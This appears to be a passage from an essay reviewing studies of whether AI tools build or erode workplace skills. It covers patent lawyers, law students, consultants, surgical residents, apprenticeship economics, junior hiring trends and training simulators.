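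People often cite two other workplace experiments for the opposite conclusion, that workers with a good AI tool stop learning. Neither shows quite that.

For the first study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The job required strong math skills, and the applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against a test score. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work alone or with an AI tool that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly 100 percent of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their tool was.

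People without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 percent tool spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the 85 percent tool spent no extra time. Dell'Acqua argues that a better tool gives people less reason to check it, so they may make worse decisions than people with a weaker one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters chose correctly 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker tool and 74.4 percent with the better one. The one-point gap between the two tools could easily be chance. It came close to statistical significance only on a finer scale that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins also points out that the better tool would have scored 85 percent by itself, so its users did worse by overruling it.

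The experiment is even weaker evidence about skill. Collins quotes a popular summary from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better tool became less skilled and did not improve over time. But the whole task took about an hour, and nobody tested the recruiters without the tool afterwards. Each tool's advantage over working alone was about the same in the first and second halves of the scored applications. Recruiters also got no feedback on those applications, so they had little to learn from. The results fit a lapse of attention, like the one the Polish researchers suspected in their endoscopists, better than a loss of skill.

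The second experiment did include a test without AI. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) data-science tasks that most of them had no training for (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). The tasks came from BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI. Each consultant did two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. Half had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it. The others learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

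Of the 487 consultants who finished, 260 had ChatGPT. Those 260 scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on writing code, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on building a predictive model. On the coding task, they did about as well as professional data scientists who worked without AI. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on.

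These consultants had learned to do a task with help, but had gained little or no knowledge that they could use alone. This does not show that ChatGPT stopped them from learning. BCG (2024) reports that people who had done the coding task scored the same on the coding question as people who had not, so 90 minutes of coding did not measurably improve their answers. Nobody had told the consultants to expect a test. One of the five questions asked for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and about nine in ten of the consultants without ChatGPT answered it correctly, leaving little room for improvement. In the experiment with the Trio library, by contrast, the group without AI clearly learned more than the group with it.

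Time could explain much of the difference between the consultants and the support agents. The consultants had at most three hours with the tool on unfamiliar work. The agents used theirs every day, and after a month they too showed little gain during outages. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that agents get feedback and people who copy a finished solution do not. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees the customer's reaction within minutes and soon handles a similar case. Tsipursky acknowledges that no study has tested this by randomly giving some workers feedback and others none. Support agents reach a steady speed within a year, so they may be a poor guide to professions with much longer training, such as patent law.

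### Who gains from the experts' methods

The assistant helped novices by copying the practices of the best agents, who benefited little from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so it is unknown whether the company rewarded the best agents. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, such as a number of chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's income.

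The managers thought the assistant had probably raised some bonuses. They also warned that companies often raise targets when too many people meet them. A top agent who had become no faster could then find the bonus harder to earn, partly because colleagues were now using that agent's methods.

This somewhat resembles Taylor's machine shop, where managers collected what the machinists knew and turned it into rules, but the assistant gives the knowledge to other workers instead of keeping it in a planning office. The experts keep their skill, but it becomes less scarce. Autor and Thompson found that wages fall when automation lets more people do an occupation's expert work, and something similar could happen here. The researchers who studied the assistant also estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. But better support might attract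 more requests, so the company could end up needing fewer workers or more.

The company paid the experts to solve one customer's problem at a time, but their replies now help with thousands of others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to the training data. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask strong agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

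There is also a practical reason to pay for this. The top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, although the quality of their chats fell slightly. If they accept an adequate suggestion instead of working out a better reply, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good new examples to copy. The researchers found no sign of this problem in the period they studied, since agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

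## Junior and senior patent lawyers using an AI drafting tool

Patent lawyers need years of supervised practice before they can draft well alone. A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. If a claim covers a chair "with four legs", a rival may be free to sell the same chair with three. A claim that covers anything a person can sit on would fail, because such things already exist. The drafter tries to claim as much as possible without covering what already exists, and adds narrower "dependent" claims to fall back on if the broadest one fails.

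A patent draft can read well and still be bad. For example, words such as "must" and "essential", which patent lawyers call "patent profanity", can needlessly narrow what the patent covers. Junior lawyers traditionally developed their judgment by searching earlier patents, drafting claims and watching seniors revise their work, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Won't Replace Patent Lawyers* (2026).

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether three months with an AI drafting tool strengthens or weakens this judgment. Autor is the economist who, with Thompson, studied how wages change when automation takes over expert tasks. The other six researchers work for Google.

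### How the trial worked

Park (2026) reports in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, that the researchers approached 24 American law firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 joined. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction. Within each firm, the researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the lawyers to the AI group and the rest to a control group, balancing the groups by experience, for a total of 90 lawyers in the AI group and 43 in the control group. They counted lawyers with at least seven years' experience as senior and the rest as junior.

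The AI group used InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool. It could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and search a document for inconsistencies. The control group kept its usual legal software and got InFlow only after the three months.

After about ten days, the lawyers received notes and drawings for a fictional invention and had two hours to write dependent claims and a detailed description. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention. The AI group could use InFlow for both drafts.

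In the last task, also at about 90 days, everyone had to correct a patent draft full of mistakes and list its strengths and weaknesses without using AI. Lawyers call this redlining, and seniors routinely do it with juniors' drafts. It was a different task from the drafting that the tool had helped with.

Six attorneys at a separate law firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Each piece went to two of them at random, who scored it from 1 to 5 on enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity" (wording the claims broadly and flexibly within the patent office's rules). The two graders' scores agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

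| Task | Who could use AI | Finished (control group, AI group) | Effect of having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, about day 10 | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34 SD better |
| Harder draft, about day 90 | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38 SD better |
| Review of a faulty draft, about day 90 | Nobody | 29, 62 | Seniors 0.45 SD better, juniors no average gain |

Juniors gained more than seniors on the drafts. The gain appeared within ten days and hardly grew over the next 80, so it probably came mostly from the tool and not from practice using it.

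In the review, however, seniors who had used InFlow for three months beat seniors in the control group by enough to move a lawyer from the 50th to about the 67th percentile. Juniors who had used it did about as well as juniors who had not. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that the juniors who had used InFlow produced more strong results and more weak ones.

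Both groups of juniors had done three more months of legal work, and those with the tool had apparently learned as much about reviewing as those without it. So the result is not deskilling or, on average, never-skilling. Some juniors with the tool may have learned less, if the spread in their scores is real.

### Equal drafts and unequal skill

Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Suppose junior lawyers average 50 points and seniors 60 without AI. With the tool, juniors might reach 58 and seniors 63, narrowing the gap from ten points to five. Three months later, without the tool, juniors might still score 50 while seniors score 65, a gap of 15 points.

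Several studies support the first half of Autor's phrase. In customer service, AI helped novices most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly. Where it did improve the work, the weakest students gained most.

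According to Autor, only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" could improve their own skills. A senior can compare a suggested claim with the one they would have written and work out why one is better. A junior may not be able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and so may learn little from either. Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence", because a better draft can make them think they have become better lawyers.

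A small study of data-science work fits this reading. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do the same hiring test with an AI agent. People who handed over more of the work finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and checked what the agent produced, but they finished less. The study covered only work done with the agent, so it supports the idea that experts check more, but not that they learn more.

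Other experiments found the opposite. In Bastani and Chung's trial of a tutor that chose each student's next problem to suit their level, beginners learned the most. InFlow, by contrast, helped lawyers finish a document. Perhaps beginners need a tool built for teaching, while experts can learn from one built for work. The patent trial used only InFlow, so it can't test this explanation.

The trial also didn't measure mental models, and seniors differ from juniors in other ways, including how much reviewing they do. According to Park's summary, the researchers consider the review task close to the judgment work that seniors normally do without AI. If the tool saved seniors time on drafting, they might have improved at reviewing because they spent more of the three months doing it.

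The faulty draft in the test was written by AI. Lawyers who had spent three months correcting InFlow's text may have learned how AI drafts tend to go wrong, and seniors may have learned this faster. That skill is useful but narrower than legal judgment, which a draft by a junior lawyer would have tested better.

At 90 days, the lawyers had four hours for the draft and the review together, so anyone who wrote the draft faster with InFlow had more time left for the review. That could also have raised their score without any gain in skill.

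### The junior sample and the missing lawyers

Of the 91 lawyers who finished the review, 24 were juniors, and only seven of those were in the control group, so one unusually good or bad lawyer could shift that group's average a lot. A rough calculation, which assumes that scores varied equally in all groups, gives a margin of error of about 0.9 SD either way for the juniors. A gain or loss as large as the seniors' 0.45 SD gain could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

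The result for senior lawyers is more reliable, with 45 in the AI group and 22 in the control group. But the same rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, slightly larger than the gain itself. Adjusting for differences between firms could make the estimate more precise.

The claim that AI widens the skill gap depends on the difference between its effects on seniors and juniors, which is harder to estimate than either effect alone. If the juniors' gain was exactly zero, that difference is 0.45 SD, with a margin of error of about 1 SD. Any adjustment would have to cut this margin by more than half to show that seniors gained more than juniors. The split into strong and weak results is the least secure finding, because seven juniors in the control group are too few for a good estimate of how widely juniors' scores normally vary.

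About a third of the 133 lawyers did not finish the review. The share who finished was almost the same in both groups, 67 percent in the control group and 69 percent in the AI group, so the tool does not seem to have affected how many finished. Different kinds of people may still have left each group, such as busy lawyers in one and discouraged lawyers in the other.

The trial was smaller than its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), which called for up to 350 participants to review sample drafts at the start and again after three months. In the actual trial, lawyers reviewed a draft only at the end, so Autor and colleagues can compare the groups with each other but not each lawyer with their own earlier result.

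### Google's role

Google ran the trial, paid for it and made the tool, and the participating firms depend on Google for some of their work. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the paper, an MIT committee decided that the university was not engaged in the research. Google describes the paper as independent research that Autor did as a visiting fellow at the company.

Google's interests clearly shaped one part of the design. According to the registration, the AI group was made twice the size of the control group because of difficulty in recruiting and Google's "product user acquisition goals". An even split would have put more juniors in the control group, where they were most needed.

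Bias is less likely to explain the results. The graders worked for another firm and did not know who had used the tool, and a company hoping to advertise its product would be unlikely to want a finding that junior lawyers learn nothing extra from it. The lawyers are a less typical group, since their firms had agreed to take part and picked them.

InFlow never became a separate product, although Google moved its features into other tools. Newer systems do more of the drafting. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta say experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI. Both companies sell or develop AI, so their lawyers are not neutral judges. If they are right, patent lawyers will spend more of their time reviewing, which is the skill that the trial tested without AI.

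### Law students who used AI from the start

A trial at the University of Minnesota seems to contradict the idea that beginners learn little from AI. Four law professors there, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, recruited about 100 upper-level law students, according to the law school's *Research Insights*. The students spent about three hours on a property law question about restrictions that bind an object's new owner after a sale. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the trial's paper, describes the four tasks.

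1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo explaining the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI and without the sources.
3. They had up to an hour to write a second memo, applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody had AI, but students could look at their own first memo.
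4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The trial therefore compared students who used AI from the start with students who used it only for final editing. The first group had instructions to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, check its answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions.

Students who used AI first wrote better first memos in less time, did no worse on the multiple-choice questions testing their understanding of the rule, and wrote better second memos without AI. The last result contradicted the professors' preregistered prediction that these students would be worse at applying the rule once they no longer had AI.

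In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Schwarcz says that AI helped students understand the sources and that this understanding carried over. The evidence is that their advantage on the second memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first.

But students had their first memo in front of them while they wrote the second, so the AI group may have done better only because it had better notes, some of them written by Gemini. The closed-book questions are a better test of what students had understood, and on those the study found that AI did no harm. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objects that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. With a whole day to read, they might have caught up or moved ahead. But lawyers often work to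 short deadlines, so the comparison is still realistic.

The final revision with Gemini seemed to narrow the quality gap between the students' memos. Weak memos improved, while memos by the strongest students got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise, but says this is speculation.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect, as with the Polish colonoscopy centres that started highest. The trial can't separate the two explanations because nobody revised without AI. If AI did make the best memos worse, that was part of how it equalized performance, whereas Autor and colleagues found that the quality of patent drafts rose overall.

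### Whether the two trials agree

Both trials found that AI improved the work people did with it, and neither found that beginners on average did worse afterwards. The law students did better on a later task without AI, but the junior patent lawyers did not, even though they had more training. The Minnesota result therefore doesn't fit a strict reading of Autor's explanation, in which people need years of experience to learn from AI.

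The model is unlikely to explain the difference, since InFlow's default chat model also became Gemini 2.5 Pro during the trial. The tests differed much more. The students applied a rule that Gemini had helped them summarize an hour or two earlier, much as the Middlebury students answered questions on a topic that AI had just explained to them. The patent lawyers reviewed a draft about an invention they had never seen, so only general skill could help them. An explanation can quickly teach someone a particular rule without improving their general legal skill.

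The instructions may also matter, because the students had to check Gemini's answer against the sources, while the patent lawyers could use InFlow as they liked. A junior who always checked might have learned as much as the students did, and one who never checked might have learned nothing, which would also produce the wider spread of scores. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some juniors to check the tool's work in a set way.

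The students had also finished at least a year of law school, and Schwarcz is cautious about letting first-year students use AI before they have the basic skills. He considers the long-term effects the biggest risk. Students will forget most of the tort and contract law they learn, he says, so he mainly tries to teach them how to learn a new area of law. Three hours, or even three months, is too short to show whether regular use of AI weakens that ability.

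## Apprenticeship when AI does the trainees' work

The junior patent lawyers still had drafts to write, with or without the tool. Other trainees lose part of their work because the people who train them no longer need help with it. Apprenticeship, in the broad sense, means learning a trade or profession by doing real work beside more experienced people, with or without a formal contract, and it works only while those people have some use for a beginner.

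### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

Surgical residents (doctors training in a specialty) faced this problem before generative AI existed. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs other people's hands inside the patient, so residents take over more of the operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls instruments on robotic arms from a console. MIT Technology Review reports that the residents' "hands in patient" roles became superfluous.

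Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared how residents learned the two kinds of surgery. Beane watched 94 operations at five hospitals, for a total of 478 hours, according to an article quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Beane then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more teaching hospitals, as well as trainees whom those surgeons considered strong or average.

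The approved way for residents to learn is to do a little more in each operation. This worked in open surgery but failed in robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot. American surgeons did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012, so this gap in practice mattered more each year.

A small minority of residents learned anyway. Some specialized in robotic surgery as early as medical school and got less general training as a result. They also spent hundreds of extra hours practicing on simulators and watching recordings of operations, and found chances to operate with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning, and writes on the website of the American Association for Physician Leadership that hospitals tolerate it because of its results.

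Beane saw directly how little the residents did, so that evidence is strong. But the study relied on senior surgeons' opinions of who was good, rather than a test of skill. The few residents who succeeded may also have been unusually determined, and their methods might not work for others.

A surgeon controlled the robots in these operating rooms throughout, so the robots made no decisions. Residents lost practice because the surgeon could operate without their help. Generative AI can also reduce trainees' practice when a senior lawyer gets a first draft from a chatbot instead of an associate.

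### How routine work pays for training

The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm won't pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms get round this by giving beginners work that earns the firm money while they learn. For instance, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

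Suppose a firm pays a trainee $50,000. The trainee does routine work worth $40,000, uses up $20,000 of senior staff's time, and later, once trained, returns $35,000 to the firm, so the firm gains $5,000. If AI cuts the value of the trainee's routine work to $25,000, the firm loses $10,000 and stops hiring trainees, even though they are as able as before.

| | Before AI | AI does much of the routine work | AI also makes trained staff more valuable |
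|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | +40 | +25 | +25 |
| Later return | +35 | +35 | +50 |
| Pay | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Seniors' time | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +5 | −10 | +5 |

The last column shows how AI could also make training profitable for the firm again. If trained people get more done with AI, and the later return rises from 35 to 50, the firm again gains 5. But it takes a bigger risk, because more of its return comes after the training ends. A trainee who leaves at that point would have cost the firm 30 before AI and would cost it 45 with AI.

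The trainee could offer to work for 40 instead of 50, and the firm would break even. But beginners have to live on their pay, and they can rarely borrow against their future earnings, because a lender can't repossess skills. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models beginners who have only their labour to offer in exchange for training. AI makes that labour less valuable, so a traineeship that would benefit both the firm and the trainee may never start.

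### When AI makes training more worthwhile

AI raises the floor, meaning the level a beginner must reach before being of any use, and it can also raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained person can produce. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare these effects using the expertise leverage ratio, which is the ceiling divided by the floor. They find that apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI if the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72.

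A simplified version of the argument shows where this odd number comes from. The firm has knowledge to sell, and the trainee pays for it with work. A trainee who learned everything in the first month could leave in the second, so the firm teaches gradually and makes sure that finishing the training is always just worth more than leaving. Let *Y* be the yearly output of a fully trained person and *r* the rate at which people discount future income. A trainee with *t* years still to go must then know just enough to produce

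y = Y × e^(−rt)

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work from the trainee, but the trainee is less skilled at the start. The most profitable length is 1/*r* years, where *r* is the annual discount rate, so at a rate of 10 percent the training takes ten years. At the most profitable length, the trainee starts at *Y*/*e*, or about 37 percent of a trained person's output, *Y*.

If AI alone can produce less than that 37 percent, the firm can keep its plan. If AI can produce more, a trainee at the old starting level is of no use, so the firm has to bring beginners up to AI's level at once and has less left to teach in exchange for their work.

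If a trained lawyer produces 300 a year and AI alone produces 80, the ratio is 3.75 and nothing changes. If AI produces 150, the ratio is 2, the training shrinks to about seven years, and the value of the trainee's work to the firm falls by about 6 percent. If AI produces 240, the training lasts little more than two years and that value falls by about half. In this version, apprenticeships become less profitable after the ratio drops below *e*, slowly and then quickly, and end only when they no longer cover the cost of the seniors' time.

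In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between the floor, which is what AI produces alone, and the ceiling, which is what a company's best-trained people produce with AI. A company would have to measure both to know which is rising faster, and both keep changing. If the ceiling rises faster, juniors will start on harder work and have more to learn.

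In Ide's model, it also matters whom beginners learn from, even if the number of jobs stays the same. A beginner who works for an expert becomes as skilled as that expert, and the best experts each train several beginners, so their methods spread. Suppose a leading firm and an average firm each hire ten juniors. The leading firm's juniors end up with a skill of 100 and the others with 70, an average of 85. If AI lets the leading firm manage with five, and the average firm hires the other five, all 20 juniors still have jobs, but their average skill falls to 77.5, and they will later train the next generation.

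Output rises as soon as firms automate, so the loss is easy to miss. But automation can also spread the leading firm's methods faster. If AI saves the firm so much supervision that it takes on three times as many cases, each with half as many juniors, it will hire 15 juniors instead of ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss better than the gain, but most of it is about how many juniors firms hire, not where the people they don't hire go. There are only anecdotes about where they go, such as reports of graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them.

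### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies junior jobs using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed occupations.

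Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, and a year earlier this gap was 15 percent. The gap doesn't measure how many young people lost their jobs, since total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

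Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people. Departures have fallen in exposed jobs at least as much as in others. This displacement largely affects people who were never hired, so it would not show up in a count of layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. Several other causes are possible.

**Earlier trends.** Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had reversed by November 2022 and that the decline has continued for more than three years since.

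Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which could have slowed hiring. But adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates barely changes the gap. The same economists also note in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring in particular fell.

**Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found the link. The results probably differ because the two teams used different data.

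Jobs exposed to AI employ many graduates. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points and is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

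The American Community Survey, a national survey, provides the result that is hardest to set aside. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, which could have been zero, while payroll data showed a gap of about 13 points. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so it doesn't reflect the whole country. However, the survey figures stop in 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since.

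Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do tasks outright, and there was no consistent fall where they mainly use it to help them work. This pattern points towards AI as a cause, because interest rates and remote work wouldn't predict it.

According to Brookings, Hosseini and Lichtinger examined résumés and job postings covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. They found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. But the firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that had embraced remote work were more likely to do so. AI probably caused part of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody knows how much.

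### From fewer juniors to fewer experts

Whatever its cause, this displacement leads to never-skilling, but the shortage of experts appears only years later. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year, of whom 400 become seniors ten years later, replacing the 400 who retire each year. If firms cut junior hiring by a fifth, the number of seniors stays the same for a decade. After that, only 320 new seniors arrive each year, and after five such years the profession is 400 seniors short. Hiring more juniors then would take another ten years to produce more seniors.

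Each firm can save money by hiring seniors its rivals trained instead of training its own, but if every firm does this, there will be no seniors left to hire. The Brookings commentary calls this a coordination failure that no single firm can solve. It adds that some judgment comes only from years of junior work inside a particular organization, so a firm couldn't get it by hiring seniors from elsewhere, even if other firms kept training them.

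The forecast shortage of seniors may not happen if firms need fewer of them because AI takes over senior work too. AI may also help beginners learn faster, as it seems to have done for customer-service agents, and fewer juniors might leave their profession early if jobs become harder to find. Young people who missed out on a first job in 2023 would normally have become seniors in the 2030s, so today's data cannot show whether the shortage will come.

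### Asking AI instead of colleagues

Juniors who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and conducted 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. It found that engineers now first ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. One engineer said that junior people came with questions less often, and some reported fewer chances to mentor. People who build an AI assistant probably use it more than most, so other workplaces may change less or later.

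In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office and professional workers to read short descriptions of work situations that varied in whether and how someone used AI, then rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Participants said they would be less likely to ask after work done with AI, especially after brainstorming. The effect was stronger among non-managers than managers. Participants were more willing to ask if the AI was in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

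However, the participants were only predicting what they would do in an imagined situation. Real workers might still ask a colleague because they eat lunch together or have a meeting that afternoon.

Chow and colleagues attribute the drop to the social drawbacks of asking. People who ask a colleague admit they don't know something and may feel they owe a favour, but they can ask a chatbot at any time without being judged. The drawbacks affect beginners most, because they have the most to ask and want to look competent.

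Some workers who use AI still consult colleagues. An accountant in the interview study *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described confirming AI answers with seniors and colleagues. A survey of more than 1,600 American salaried workers, summarized in The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), suggests a larger shift. More than a third said that knowledge now passes between people mainly through AI, though the survey did not check this impression.

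When juniors ask fewer questions, mentors face fewer of the interruptions that experienced people often complain about, but they also lose a way of finding out what a junior has misunderstood. If a junior asks a colleague how to word a clause, the colleague may say that the contract doesn't need it, whereas a chatbot may just supply the wording.

AI can also help teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed solutions that balanced the two.

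The experiment did not test what anyone learned. But if a manager took the result as a reason to stop pairing people, juniors would lose a chance to see how a senior works through a problem. Anthropic's Claude Code team noticed a similar loss. Its engineering head told Fortune (2026) that working mostly with agents began to feel lonely, so the company introduced hackathons and lunches at which engineers program in pairs. "Every time I watch someone work, I learn something myself as well," she said.

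### Simulated practice

Some firms are trying to replace the lost work with simulations. Emexmag reports that KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, estimates that AI now handles routine analysis and checking that used to take up six of a junior's eight working hours. *KPMG Is Testing a New AI-Powered Tax Simulation Tool* (2026) reports that the firm plans to give its 10,000 tax staff a program called TaxSIM. CFO Brew's *KPMG to roll out accounting simulator* describes exercises in which a trainee reviews a tax return and gets feedback from an AI character, or deals with a client who hands in documents late.

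KPMG's head of tax, Ann Holley, doubts that the old work taught much judgment, and recalls keying in account numbers from a printout six inches thick. She is probably right about that task, but the lawyer Stevie Cline thinks drafting and research are different. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline argues that an associate who has written forty motions has learned something that reading forty good ones can't teach, and that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. The paper offers no data for this, and the patent-law trial counts against the strong version of the argument, because juniors who had drafted with AI did about as well when working without it as juniors who had not.

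DepoSim, made by AltaClaro and Verbit, lets trainees at law firms practice depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before a trial. It supplies an AI witness, an opposing lawyer and a court reporter, then grades the trainee's questioning against a list of skills. Runyon explains in *How AI simulation could reshape legal training and education* that the witness has a fixed set of facts but can answer freely, and that trainers can make the witness more hostile. Some mentors begin their coaching with the program's feedback, which keeps a senior lawyer involved.

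Six large American firms tried DepoSim for five weeks. LawNext (2026) reports that 97 percent of participants strongly agreed that it was valuable for training and 94 percent would use it again. Legaltech News' *A Different Kind of Pilot* (2026) reports that by June 2026 four of the firms, including Orrick and Littler, had made it part of associates' training. But the evaluation consisted of user surveys and feedback meetings, according to Legal IT Insider's *AltaClaro and Verbit launch DepoSim for simulated deposition training*. Participants spent about 160 hours on the program in total, or about 27 per firm. The pilot did not measure whether they later questioned real witnesses better. Satisfaction is weak evidence of learning, since students in the Turkish trial thought a tutor had helped them when their exam scores had not improved. KPMG has also published no test of whether TaxSIM improves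 unassisted work.

Researchers have tested a simulator more carefully in counselling. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors practised by text with AI patients in a 75-minute session. A random half also got AI feedback on their replies. That group improved by 0.32 to 0.39 SD at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. The group that only practised improved at neither, and its empathy fell by 0.52 SD.

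Louie and colleagues propose an explanation for the fall that amounts to mis-skilling. They suggest that the novices learned to give less unwanted advice because the AI patients objected to it, but gradually stopped bothering with warmth because the patients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies. Trainees learn whatever a simulator's characters respond to, so a simulated tax client or hostile witness with a similar flaw could teach bad habits too.

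The experiment was short, software scored the conversations, and no group went without practice. It shows that feedback matters, but not how the counsellors would do with real clients months later. A follow-up in psychotherapy classes, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and Yang, 2026), compared ways of reviewing a practice conversation. Students got the most out of AI feedback when they also reflected on individual things they had said, and they liked comparing the AI's suggestions with their own. The study measured engagement and educational value, not skill with patients.

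The surgical residents had simulators too. Those who succeeded spent hundreds of hours on them but also found ways to operate on real patients, which suggests that simulation alone was not enough. Aviation combines simulation with real practice. Cline notes that American regulators responded to pilots' fading manual skills by advising airlines to give them chances to fly by hand and to check their proficiency, and that the legal profession has nothing similar.

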